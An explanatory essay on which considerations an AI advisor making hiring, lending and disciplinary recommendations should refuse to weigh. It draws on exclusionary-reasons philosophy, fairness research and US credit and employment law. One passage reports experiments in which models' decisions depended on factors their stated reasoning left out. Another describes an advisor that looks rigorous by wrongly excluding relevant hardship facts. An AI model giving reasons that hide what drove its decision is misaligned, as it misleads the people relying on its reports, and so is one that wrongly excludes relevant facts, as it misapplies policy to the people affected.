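# Which considerations an AI advisor should refuse to weigh in decisions about people

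## What it means to refuse to weigh a consideration

An AI advisor is a language model that recommends a decision about a person, whether or not a human makes the final choice. Managers use such models to decide whom to hire and how to discipline staff, and loan officers use them to decide which applications to approve. The user usually supplies a file, such as a résumé and cover letter, a credit report, or notes from a disciplinary meeting. A consideration is any fact or appeal in the file that could count for or against a decision, and some considerations should not affect the outcome. Courts dealt with this problem in the rules of evidence and in discrimination law long before AI advisors existed, and philosophers have studied it by asking how one reason can defeat another.

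Three invented files illustrate this. In the first, a freight company wants a dispatcher with two years' experience who can work one weekend in four. One applicant has six years' experience and did well on the company's scheduling exercise. She mentions in her cover letter that she has a three-month-old baby and would like to work closer to home.

A credit union normally lends only to people with a credit score of at least 660, though its loan officers may make exceptions. A man with a score of 652 asks to borrow $9,000. He writes that he missed two card payments in the spring while his daughter was in the hospital for emergency surgery, and that he has nowhere else to turn.

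The last file concerns an employee with a clean nine-year record who claimed 31 hours she had not worked. She spent those hours caring for her dying father. She admitted the false claim when her manager asked, and wrote a letter saying how ashamed she was. The company handbook allows anything from a written warning to dismissal.

All three files contain a sympathy cue, meaning content that invites pity or warmth, such as a hardship story, a plea or an expression of remorse. That alone doesn't mean an AI advisor should treat them alike.

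### Four ways a consideration can fail to decide a case

The borrower's story might be untrue. If he has no daughter, there is nothing to weigh, however moving his letter is. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that only facts, not our beliefs about them, determine what we ought to do. Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, explains this view and complicates it, since people often have to act while unsure of the facts. An AI advisor is nearly always in that position, because it has the letter but cannot telephone the hospital. The story could still be true, so it is sensible to ask for a discharge note before fully accepting or dismissing it.

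A true consideration may still be irrelevant because it has no bearing on what the decision is for. For example, the fact that a borrower's daughter plays the cello has no bearing on whether he will repay. Sometimes a consideration would be relevant if not for a further fact. A glowing reference counts in the dispatcher's favor until the company learns that the referee never worked with her. Piller (2006), in *Kinds of Practical Reasons*, calls this cancelling and gives the example of a promise to a robber not to call the police. A promise is normally a reason to do what was promised, but this one is not because of the circumstances in which it was made.

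A consideration can also be true and relevant but outweighed by others. The employee's nine clean years are a reason for leniency. If she had gone on to blame a colleague for the false entries, the clean years might not have saved her job, but they would still have counted.

Finally, a consideration is excluded if the decision-maker ought not to act on it even though it is true, relevant and perhaps weighty. Suppose the freight company's attendance records show that parents of infants miss more weekend shifts. The baby would then be evidence about the dispatcher's likely attendance, but the company should still set it aside. Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* compares exclusion to the American rule that keeps illegally obtained evidence out of criminal trials. That rule can disqualify a confession without showing that it was unreliable or giving the jury new evidence of innocence.

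A consideration that is neither irrelevant nor excluded is admissible: the advisor may weigh it, and it may win or lose.

Outweighing a consideration and excluding it are easy to confuse because they often produce the same recommendation. Suppose an AI advisor scores job candidates out of 100 and takes two points off a dispatcher's score because of her baby, lowering it from 84 to 82. If her nearest rival has 75, she still gets the job, and the manager might conclude that the baby made no difference. If the rival has 83, she loses the job because of the deduction. An advisor that excluded the baby would recommend her in both cases, since her score would stay at 84. A fact that is outweighed in one case can therefore decide a closer one, which an excluded fact should never do. Anyone who checks an advisor only on cases with a clear winner will be unable to tell whether it excludes a fact or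 just gives it little weight.

Another practical difference is that an outweighed consideration may eventually win if it becomes stronger, while strengthening an excluded one should have no effect. Adams gives the example of a vegetarian looking at a hamburger. However tasty a cook makes the burger, the vegetarian gains no reason to eat it, because taste doesn't count in that choice. Likewise, if the company has excluded family circumstances, having twins rather than one baby should make no difference to its decision.

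### The soldier and the van

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz argued that we can have reason to set aside a fact that bears on a decision, because there are two levels of reasons. First-order reasons count for or against doing something. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons or, in the definition that Piller quotes, "a second-order reason to refrain from acting for some reason".

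Raz gives the example of Jeremy, a soldier whose commanding officer orders him to take and use a tradesman's van. A friend urges Jeremy to disobey and has weighty arguments. Jeremy doesn't deny that the friend may be right, but he thinks it doesn't matter, because a subordinate should obey even a mistaken order. On Raz's account, the order excludes the tradesman's interests from Jeremy's deliberation rather than outweighing them. As Perry explains, an exclusionary reason prevails over a first-order reason because it ranks higher, however weighty the first-order reason is. The exclusion has limits, since Jeremy would refuse to commit an atrocity. Some philosophers, including Himma (2024), deny that deliberation ever needs the concept of an exclusionary reason.

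In the dispatcher's file, a company rule against weighing family circumstances has the same effect as the officer's order. Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, points out that on Raz's view a request adds a reason but leaves the person who receives it free to weigh the pros and cons, while an order from someone in authority does not. The borrower's plea is a request, so at most it gives the credit union one more reason to approve the loan. It cannot exclude the score of 652 from consideration, though a credit union rule that pleas don't count could exclude the plea.

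An exclusion can also rest on the decision-maker's inability to judge something reliably. In another of Raz's examples, which Piller retells, a person turns down a complicated financial offer because she is too tired to judge it, and she has no view on whether it is good. Similarly, a credit union might bar its AI advisor from acting on hardship letters because the model cannot tell whether a letter is honest or just well written. The credit union could still consider hardship relevant and send the letters to a human.

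An exclusion applies to only one kind of choice. Adams discusses a father who promises to choose his son's school on the son's interests alone. The promise rules out cost and the neighbors' opinions as grounds for that choice, but he will still have to pay the fees, and he may reasonably wish they were lower. Similarly, the freight company should disregard the baby when choosing a dispatcher, but should take it into account a month later if she asks about parental leave.

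Depending on the case, an exclusion may bar only reasons against an action or also reasons for it. According to Heuer's *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, a promise to meet a friend for lunch excludes my tiredness as a reason to stay away, but I do nothing wrong if I go because I expect to enjoy myself. In hiring, a rule against weighing family circumstances has to bar favors as well as penalties, because if an AI advisor favors the dispatcher out of warmth toward a new mother, somebody else loses the job.

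### Terms from discrimination law

Statutes impose many of the exclusions that bind an AI advisor. A prohibited basis is a characteristic that a law forbids the decision-maker to use, such as race or marital status. Prohibited bases vary with the law and the kind of decision.

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently on a prohibited basis. If the freight company rejected the dispatcher because she has an infant, but hired men with infants, it would be treating her differently because of her sex.

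Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a neutral rule that lacks sufficient justification. When an employer's neutral test disproportionately screens out people of one race or sex, US law requires the test to be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", according to *Assessing Adverse Impact in Software, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination.

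A proxy is a permitted fact that stands in for a prohibited basis because the two are correlated. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes an alleged example from Montgomery County, Maryland. The district considered the poverty level of applicants' schools, and parents say it designed this race-neutral policy to admit more Black and Latino children at the expense of Asian Americans.

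In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact violate the Constitution, but its opinion does not change the statute or end private lawsuits (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*).

### What a language model does with the file

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, across an enormous body of writing. They then train it on examples and ratings of good answers so that it follows instructions. The model doesn't have to be built for hiring or lending. A manager can paste in a job description and a cover letter and ask for a recommendation. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

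Anything in the prompt, the text the model receives, can influence the answer. A mechanism called attention feeds information from earlier tokens into the computation for later ones, so the sentence about the baby goes into the same computation as the sentence about six years' experience. Training may have reduced the effect of the sentence about the baby almost to nothing, but the model still processes it. A manager who adds "ignore the baby" may well reduce its effect further, but this doesn't remove the sentence from the prompt.

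When people read a model's answer, they confuse mentioning a fact with weighing it or citing it. A model mentions a fact if the fact appears in the answer. It weighs the fact if changing that fact alone would change the recommendation or how likely the model is to give it. It cites the fact if the answer gives it as a reason for the recommendation.

Any of these can occur without the others, or nearly so. An answer might mention that the dispatcher has a baby and correctly state that this did not affect the recommendation. Another might reject her over doubts about her "long-term commitment" without mentioning the baby, even though the same model would have recommended her if the letter had left the baby out. Experiments have found cases where a model's decision depended on factors that its stated reasoning omitted. An answer can also cite the father's illness as a reason for leniency toward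 the employee when the model would have proposed the same warning without it.

*Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons* (Hatzistavrou 2012) distinguishes three things an exclusion might forbid: acting on a reason, thinking about it, and reopening a question already settled. Raz officially accepted only the bar on acting. In a passage that Heuer quotes, he wrote of someone subject to an exclusionary reason, "I do not mean that he must not think of them". On that reading, an AI advisor may mention that someone has a baby, so long as the baby doesn't affect the recommendation. Mentioning it is probably riskier for a model than for a person, though, because a model computes each word from text that includes what it has already written. Hatzistavrou's own proposal, that exclusion also bars reopening the question, is useful here too, because an advisor following a sound rule about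 family circumstances shouldn't reconsider the rule each time it receives an unusually moving letter.

### Two opposite errors

Refusing to weigh a consideration means not counting it for or against anyone. An AI advisor weighs the dispatcher's baby if it rates her lower for having one, and also if it rates her higher. If the credit union has ruled out pleas, the advisor weighs one when it approves the loan because the borrower sounds desperate. This wrongs another applicant with a score of 652 who writes a dull letter.

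Refusing to weigh a consideration can also exclude relevant facts. If his daughter's surgery caused the two missed payments and she has since recovered, the borrower's letter contains some evidence about whether he will repay, which is what the credit union wants to know. An advisor that disregards the whole letter as emotional material loses that evidence. The same mistake could do more harm to the employee, who may lose her job. Her father's illness doesn't show that the timesheets were accurate, but it may be mitigation, a fact that lowers the proper penalty. If the company's policy calls for considering mitigation, an advisor that refuses to look at the illness has misapplied the policy.

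Wrongly excluding a consideration is harder to notice than wrongly weighing one, because refusing to weigh something can easily look like rigor. Guarding against one error can also cause the other. A blanket instruction to disregard personal circumstances would protect the dispatcher but harm the employee. An advisor that followed it would never change a recommendation because of a baby, a surgery or a death in the family, so it would get a perfect score on a test that checked only for such changes.

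## Stating the purpose of the decision and what bears on it

Whether a fact in a file is relevant depends on what the decision is for. The first step is therefore to write the purpose down in a sentence or two, preferably before anyone opens a file. Then, for each file, the advisor or its user lists every consideration, including those that seem too obvious or too moving to need listing, and writes beside each one how it bears on the purpose.

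A path is a short chain of steps from a fact to the purpose of the decision, each of which a colleague could dispute. "She has six years' experience, so she has probably dealt with late trucks and double bookings, so she should schedule well" is a path. "It would be kind to hire her" is not a path unless kindness is part of what the company wants from the appointment. Considerations without a path are irrelevant and drop out. The rest stay on the list for now, although the law or a moral reason may still exclude them.

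Suppose that in the three invented files, the freight company wants someone who will schedule well and cover one weekend in four, the credit union wants to lend to members who will repay, and the employer in the third file wants a penalty that fits what the employee did and discourages false timesheets.

| File | Consideration | Path to the purpose | Does it bear on the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
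| Dispatcher | Six years' experience, good scheduling exercise | Past work and a sample of the job both predict how well she will schedule | Yes |
| Dispatcher | Three-month-old baby | Parents of infants may miss more weekend shifts | Only if attendance records bear this out, and then it may still be excluded |
| Dispatcher | Wants to work closer to home | A shorter commute may make her likelier to stay | Weakly |
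| Borrower | Credit score of 652 | Past repayment predicts future repayment | Yes |
| Borrower | Missed two payments during his daughter's surgery | If the surgery caused the missed payments and is over, the score understates his chance of repaying | Yes, if true |
| Borrower | Has nowhere else to turn | Other lenders may have refused him, and nobody may help if he falls behind | Possibly, but against him |
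| Borrower | Daughter plays the cello | None | No |
| Employee | Claimed 31 hours she had not worked | This is the misconduct | Yes |
| Employee | Nine clean years | She is less likely to do it again, and a good record may reduce what she deserves | Yes |
| Employee | Was caring for her dying father | It may reduce her blame, and the situation will not recur | Yes, for the penalty but not for whether she did it |
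| Employee | Admitted it when asked, wrote a letter of shame | Both suggest she will be honest in future, though she wrote the letter after her manager had found out | Yes, the letter less so |

The borrower's letter takes up three rows because it contains three considerations. An advisor that treated it as one item, "hardship letter", would have to accept or reject the surgery and the plea together. The paths in the dispatcher's and borrower's files are all predictions, while some in the employee's file concern what she did and how far she was to blame.

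### Why the purpose determines which reasons count

In "The Idea of Equality" (1962, reprinted in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, 2005), the philosopher Bernard Williams began with the weak principle that we should be able to give a reason whenever we treat people differently. This permits almost anything, since a bigot can offer skin color as his reason. Williams therefore added that the reason must be relevant to the good people are receiving and must actually determine who receives it.

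Williams's example is medicine. He wrote that, leaving aside prevention, "the proper ground of distribution of medical care is ill health". Where treatment costs money, a rich patient and a poor patient with the same illness get different care. Williams called this irrational because illness is the reason for treatment but doesn't determine who gets it. His second requirement matters for AI advisors because a model's behavior can differ from the stated policy. A credit union may sincerely believe that only the prospect of repayment should count, while its AI advisor approves the applicants who write the most moving letters.

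Michael Walzer applied a similar idea to many goods in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). According to Ronald Dworkin's review in The New York Review of Books, Walzer thought a society's shared understandings give each kind of good its own principle of distribution. In our society, medicine should be distributed by need, punishment by desert, higher education by talent, and jobs by the needs of the employer. This explains why a dying father can count in the employee's favor in a decision about punishment, but an equally sad story would not help an applicant get hired for the dispatcher's job.

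Walzer argues that injustice typically occurs when people use one good they hold to get another. His examples, in his reply to Dworkin in The New York Review of Books, include wealthy people buying offices and the poor being punished rather than the guilty. A borrower who gets a loan because he writes well is a minor case of this.

### Who gets to say what the purpose is

A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* states Williams's argument about medicine as two premises. The first is that our reasons for distributing a good should reflect our reasons for providing it, and the second is that we provide medical care because people are ill. The handout raises objections to both, drawing partly on Robert Nozick. Doctors also provide care to earn a living, so a patient's ability to pay looks relevant from their point of view. And if the first premise held generally, barbers would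 have to give haircuts to whoever needed them most.

Williams discussed a more troublesome case, the defender of Britain's expensive private schools. Critics complain that these schools take dull children from rich homes and turn away bright ones from poor homes. The defender can reply that the schools exist to maintain a tradition of leadership, and that children whose parents attended are best suited to maintain it. He has turned parentage into a merit by rewriting the purpose. A manager at the freight company could do the same by asking for "a dispatcher without competing commitments", which would make the baby one of the most important facts in the file.

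Williams answered that education can rationally serve only a limited number of purposes, so only a limited number of qualities can count as grounds for receiving it. This rules out absurd purposes, but maintaining a tradition of leadership and wanting a committed dispatcher aren't absurd. He makes a more useful point in the same essay, that people who discriminate by color rarely cite color alone. They claim that it goes with stupidity or irresponsibility, which everyone agrees would be relevant. Williams objected to such a person that "his reasons are dictated by his policies, and not conversely".

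An auditor can check whether the freight company really cares about competing commitments. If it does, it will have asked other applicants about second jobs, evening classes and weekend football, and sometimes turned them down because of the answers. If a baby is the only commitment it has ever considered, someone wrote the purpose to justify considering the baby. That is harder to do when the company sets its purpose before applications arrive and uses it for all of them.

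Nozick's objection has less force against this procedure than against Williams, because the procedure requires only that an organization state a lawful purpose and keep to it. It doesn't depend on every good having one true purpose. A barber, for example, may cut hair for money, in which case ability to pay is relevant to whose hair he cuts.

People can still honestly disagree about a decision's purpose. A credit union belongs to its members, and some of them may think it exists partly to help people through bad times. For them, having nowhere else to turn would count in a borrower's favor. Dworkin raised a similar objection to Walzer, doubting that what a good means could give definite answers when people dispute the meaning. Walzer replied that social critics usually appeal to principles their audience already knows. I doubt that this would settle an argument among the credit union's members,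 who could all appeal to familiar principles. The board should decide, in writing, how much risk it will accept to help members in trouble. An AI advisor shouldn't decide this anew each time a borrower writes about their hardship.

### When a plea predicts default

Even when people agree on the purpose of a decision, relying on a relevant fact can produce an unfair choice. Williams imagined a society that used to recruit its prestigious warriors from rich families and now picks them by a test of strength. Warriors need to be strong, but the poor are too badly nourished to pass, so the rich still win nearly every place. Similarly, a fact may help a lender predict who will repay even though the lender ought not to use it.

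*When Words Sweat* (Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein, 2019) gives a more awkward example from Prosper, an American website where individuals lend to one another. The study covered all 122,479 loan requests posted between April 2007 and October 2008, for $1,000 to $25,000. Prosper verified the borrowers' financial details, but borrowers could write whatever they liked in a text box. Lenders funded 19,446 of the requests, and about a third of those borrowers defaulted.

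The researchers tested whether the text predicted default beyond what lenders already knew. They turned each request into counts of common words and two-word phrases, along with measures such as length and spelling mistakes. They combined five statistical models, training them on nine-tenths of the funded loans and testing them on the remaining tenth, and repeated this with different splits. The financial and demographic data included credit grade, debt, location and the interest rate set by lenders' bidding. The researchers also coded each borrower's apparent race, sex and age from photographs. US law forbids lenders to discriminate on these grounds, but the researchers included them to measure what the text added beyond them.

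The researchers scored each model by its area under the curve, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen repaid loan better odds of repayment than a randomly chosen defaulted one. Guessing would score 50%. The model using financial and demographic data scored 70.72%, the one using only the text scored 66.69%, and the one using both scored 72.60%. Adding the text therefore raised the score by slightly less than two percentage points overall, and by about three for borrowers with the lowest credit grades, whose financial records were least informative. The gain is small, but the researchers roughly calculated that a lender who used the text to choose 1,000 of the funded loans, at $1,000 each, would have earned $57,571 more.

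The words associated with default are largely those people use to ask for sympathy. Defaulting borrowers wrote more about family, God, divorce and hardship, and pleaded more, with phrases such as "need help" and "please help". The word "god" was twice as likely to appear in a defaulted request as in a repaid one, while "reinvest" was 4.8 times as likely to appear in a repaid one. Netzer and colleagues imagine two people with identical finances who each want $2,000 for a roof. One mentions a long marriage and two wonderful boys, asks God to bless the lender and promises to repay. The other explains that the roof leaks and that he pays his bills on time. They estimated that the first borrower was about eight times as likely to default as the second.

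Lenders had partly noticed this. Words associated with default also tended to appear in requests that lenders turned down, but the correlation was only 0.35. Judged by default rates, lenders were too hard on borrowers who offered to explain their situation and too easy on those who wrote "god bless" or mentioned payday loans.

The pleading borrowers were not necessarily lying. The researchers found that defaulters' style resembled that of liars in earlier studies, but in their paper they disclaim any finding of intentional deceit and suggest that borrowers may have been revealing doubts about whether they could repay. American Banker's *Can words used in loan applications reveal creditworthiness?* was less careful, reporting that the researchers saw the first borrower's sob story as a possible sign that he meant to deceive. A plainer explanation is that people in trouble write about their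 troubles, and credit grades record only some of those troubles.

The result is limited because the researchers could observe repayment only on loans that lenders had funded, and many of those came due during a severe recession. Borrowers can also now have a language model write the request, so a pattern in how borrowers wrote in 2007 is weak evidence about someone who does this. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* investigates the effect of such rewriting by having ChatGPT rewrite old Prosper descriptions, and the estimated effects depend on whether lenders adjust.

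Still, the study rules out treating every sympathy cue as irrelevant. If the pattern holds, borrowers who plead are less likely to repay. A soft-hearted loan officer might approve the credit union's borrower because he says he has nowhere else to turn, and a model trained on Prosper's records might refuse him because of the same words. Neither decision would take into account his explanation for the missed payments.

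Under the purpose test, a borrower's use of "god bless" is relevant because it predicts default, even though it doesn't cause it. Lenders use credit scores for the same reason, so a rule that excluded the phrase for not causing default would exclude credit scores too. Excluding the phrase requires a different reason, for instance that it may be a proxy for religion, or that using it penalizes borrowers for being polite. Netzer and colleagues warn that lenders who use such text must comply with fair-lending law.

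### What people think it is fair to use

Ordinary people's judgments show where disputes about how a fact bears on a decision are likely to arise, though they can't settle which facts are admissible. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 Americans, 196 of them online crowd workers and 380 from a panel that roughly matched the population. The survey was about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Participants read that judges in Florida were using a program to help decide who could be released on bail. For each of ten kinds of information, such as the defendant's school grades, they rated on a seven-point scale how fair it was that the program took it into account.

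They also rated each kind of information on eight properties:

- whether anyone can assess it reliably
- whether it is relevant to the decision
- whether it is private
- whether the person can change it by choice, which the researchers call volition
- whether it can cause the outcome, in this case breaching bail
- whether using it can cause a vicious cycle
- whether using it can harm legally protected groups
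- whether it can result from belonging to such a group

Nearly all the crowd workers thought it fair to use the current charges (95%) and the defendant's own criminal history (94%). But 71% thought it unfair to use education and school behavior, and 67% objected to using the criminal records of family and friends. Majorities rejected five of the ten kinds of information, even though the ten did not include race or sex.

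Relevance had the largest effect on whether people called information fair to use. Each additional point on the relevance scale multiplied the odds that they would by 2.47, compared with 1.29 for causing the outcome, 1.27 for reliability and 1.18 for volition. The prospect of a vicious cycle lowered the odds by 16% per point and privacy by 5%, while the two properties concerning protected groups had no significant effect. The wording may explain part of relevance's lead, since anyone who agrees that information is "relevant for making this decision" has nearly agreed that it is fair to use.

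The volition result should be interpreted carefully when the fact is a hardship, because the survey asked only whether using the information was fair, without distinguishing using it against someone from using it in their favor. The researchers included volition because of the philosophical view that people shouldn't suffer for circumstances they didn't choose. That view implies that holding the surgery against the borrower would be unfair, but not that counting it in his favor would be.

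Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also found that people disagreed more about which of the eight properties a consideration has than about how those properties affect fairness. A single formula correctly predicted about 88% of fairness judgments from each person's ratings of the properties. The disagreements were mainly about facts, especially about what causes what, which is a good reason to write down the paths. If a manager and an auditor disagree about whether to consider the dispatcher's baby, they may be disagreeing about whether parents of infants miss more weekend shifts, which the company can check.

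Later research suggests this is too hopeful for some disputes. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) cites work in which very liberal respondents rated the use of various facts in bail decisions as less fair than very conservative respondents did. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people, one on hiring and one on bail. Participants across the political spectrum approved of algorithms that ignored group membership and condemned ones that favored historically privileged groups. They disagreed about algorithms that favored historically marginalized groups, along political lines in hiring and racial lines in bail. The researchers traced this disagreement partly to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalized.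 But telling participants that hiring or bail decisions had been systematically unjust did not change their opinions of these algorithms.

Public opinion can also differ from the law. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of studies, reports that people thought it more unfair to use race or political affiliation than age or health. In many settings, though, the law restricts the use of race, age and health but not political affiliation.

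People also worry about advisors that leave too much out. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) asked 777 Americans about automated decisions in health insurance, hiring, prison sentencing and mortgages. Participants significantly preferred a human decision-maker in three of the four settings, and they valued human judgment for its grasp of context and hard-to-quantify factors.

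## Applying the legal rules in lending and hiring

Once an organization has listed the facts that bear on a decision, it must find out which ones it may legally use. US lending law is a good place to start because it regulates the use of individual facts in unusual detail. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, or the good-faith use of one's rights under federal consumer credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B, whose latest amendment took effect on July 21, 2026.

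### How Regulation B treats each fact

The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows a lender to consider any information it obtains, as long as the lender does not use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis. More specific rules restrict the use of particular facts in different ways.

| Kind of rule | Provision | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Never use | § 1002.6(b)(9) | Race, color, religion, national origin and sex, or a refusal to state them |
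| Do not assume from group statistics | § 1002.6(b)(3) | Whether some category of people will have or raise children and lose income as a result |
| Use only to assess another element of creditworthiness | § 1002.6(b)(2)(iii) | Age, or income from public assistance, when the lender relies on judgment rather than a qualifying scoring system |
| Use directly only in the applicant's favor | § 1002.6(b)(2)(iv) | The age of an applicant who is 62 or older |
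| Assess individually | § 1002.6(b)(5) and its commentary | Part-time earnings, alimony, child support, retirement benefits and public assistance |
| Must consider if the applicant asks | § 1002.6(b)(6)(ii) | Evidence that a credit history misrepresents the applicant's creditworthiness |

The rule on childbearing is an exclusion in Raz's sense, because better evidence doesn't weaken it. Even if a credit union had excellent figures showing that women in their early thirties often lose income after having a baby, it could not use them against a 32-year-old woman. It may consider her actual income and how long it will probably last.

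Age is less strictly protected. The official commentary says a lender relying on judgment may not turn down an applicant for being 60, but it may ask how soon she will retire and whether her income, including her pension, will cover the payments until the loan ends. The rules on marital status are similar. Lenders must hold married and unmarried applicants to the same standards, but they may check whether state law gives a spouse a share in the house that secures the loan.

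An AI advisor can easily break the rule on individual assessment. A lender doesn't have to consider income, but if it does, it may not automatically discount alimony or part-time wages. It has to judge their reliability from the applicant's own circumstances. A language model's training data includes many accounts of former husbands who stop paying. If the model discounts an applicant's alimony because of those accounts, even though her payments have arrived every month for six years, the lender has broken the rule.

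The last row of the table matters most for the credit union's borrower. A lender that considers his credit history must also consider, if he asks, any information he presents that tends to show the history is misleading, such as his explanation of the two missed payments. The regulation doesn't define asking, but a careful lender would treat a letter offering such an explanation as a request. The credit union may still refuse the loan after considering the letter, but it would be taking a legal risk if it told its AI advisor to skip hardship letters and had nobody else read them.

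Information about his daughter's surgery falls under another federal rule, Regulation V, which generally forbids lenders to use medical information in deciding who is eligible for credit. One exception applies when a borrower specifically asks the lender to consider it because of his particular circumstances, and the lender documents the request. The credit union should therefore get that request in writing.

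### What a lender may ask

An AI advisor that interviews applicants by chat must also follow the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. A lender may not ask about birth control, the ability to have children, or plans to have or raise them. It may ask how many dependents an applicant has, how old they are and what they cost, as long as it asks without regard to sex, marital status or any other prohibited basis. The credit union may ask the borrower whether he still owes the hospital money, but not whether he hopes for another child.

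The AI advisor also may not ask a loan applicant about his wife, unless an exception applies, such as his relying on her income to repay. A model trained to make friendly conversation could easily ask about her or about plans to have children. The commentary bars lenders from weighing information that they may not obtain. It is unclear whether this covers a plan to have children that an applicant mentions unprompted, so the safer course is to leave it out of the decision.

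### Whether a language model is a scoring system

Some of these rules depend on how the lender evaluates applicants. In the definitions that the CFPB gives in § 1002.2, a credit scoring system evaluates people mechanically, from key attributes of the applicant and the transaction. To qualify for the more permissive rules on age, the system must meet four conditions:

- It uses data comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period.
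- Its developers built it to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests.
- They developed and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions get worse.

Every other way of evaluating applicants is a judgmental system. These definitions don't mention language models, so applying them to one requires inference. A general-purpose model that reads a file and recommends a decision seems to be a judgmental system. Its developers didn't build it by comparing good and bad borrowers, and the credit union has probably never validated its advice against its own loans. The model may also give different advice when someone runs the same file twice, which is hard to reconcile with evaluating people mechanically.

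A lender could perhaps build a qualifying system by training a language model on past loans to produce scores and checking them against later defaults. The models that Netzer and colleagues fitted to Prosper loans came closer to this, though a lender could not use the versions that included race and sex, because age is the only prohibited basis that a scoring system may use as a variable.

The classification affects how a lender may use age. A qualifying scoring system may treat age as a predictor if it gives applicants aged 62 and over at least as many points as the most favored younger group. A judgmental AI advisor may use age only to assess something else that has a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness. The commentary also allows lenders to combine the two systems. The credit union could keep its cutoff of 660, provided the underlying score qualifies, and have a language model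 advise on exceptions. The scoring rules would then apply to the score, and the judgmental rules to the model's advice. The Act covers both kinds of system, since the Federal Reserve's commentary applies it to all methods of credit evaluation.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

Regulation B used to include an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the regulation, introduced the test in 1977 on the strength of congressional committee reports. Under the old commentary, a lender could defend a challenged practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. The CFPB rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) replaced the test with a sentence stating that the Act does not provide for one.

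The CFPB's main argument against disparate-impact claims under the credit statute was based on the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the employment statute's phrase "otherwise adversely affect", but the credit statute only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. Opponents pointed out that punitive damages under the credit statute depend partly on how intentional the violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that intent comes in degrees. It also argued that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to take race into account to even out their results.

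The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows disparate-impact claims, and courts don't have to accept an agency's reading of a law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's. Opponents have filed at least two lawsuits against the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed another suit on October 29, which Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

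The amendment keeps every rule in the table, along with a ban on intentional proxies, which are neutral criteria that someone designs or applies to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. Suppose the credit union's AI advisor marks down letters that contain "god bless". If a manager chose the phrase to keep out religious applicants, the ban still applies. If the model learned the pattern from old loan files and nobody knew, the amended regulation probably doesn't cover it. Under the old regulation, an applicant could have argued that the practice harmed a religious group more than others.

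The case is harder when a lender discovers the pattern in an audit and keeps using the model. Commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but the agency left the question of evidence to the courts.

Removing the effects test should make less difference when a model responds to a prohibited basis itself, such as sex. If an AI advisor approves Daniel's application and rejects an otherwise identical one from Danielle, the lender appears to have considered sex, which § 1002.6(b)(9) forbids regardless of the effect on women as a group.

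Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the amendment, describes these laws in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and loans for improving or maintaining a home, so it would cover the two borrowers Netzer and colleagues imagined asking for $2,000 to fix a roof. It would not cover a man borrowing $9,000 for hospital bills unless he put up his home as collateral, but his state's law might. An anonymous commenter told the CFPB that banks would hardly change their compliance programs because state officials and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact claims.

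### Griggs, Phillips and the dispatcher's baby

Federal hiring law has no equivalent of Regulation B's fact-by-fact rules. Employers have to work from broad prohibitions and the cases that interpret them, including two the Supreme Court decided in 1971.

*Griggs v. Duke Power* concerned a power plant in North Carolina that had employed Black workers only in its labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. When Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, the company began requiring new employees in the other departments to pass two general aptitude tests, in addition to having a high school diploma. In North Carolina at the time, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees who had joined earlier without diplomas were doing their jobs well.

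The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because the company had not shown that either requirement measured ability to do the work. Chief Justice Burger wrote that tests "must measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Congress later wrote disparate impact into Title VII.

Under *Griggs*, an employer may have to show how a fact about applicants bears on the job. Suppose the freight company's AI advisor favors applicants who live near the depot, and this disproportionately screens out Black applicants. The company would then have to show that living nearby is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. A plausible guess by the model about commuting and loyalty would not be enough.

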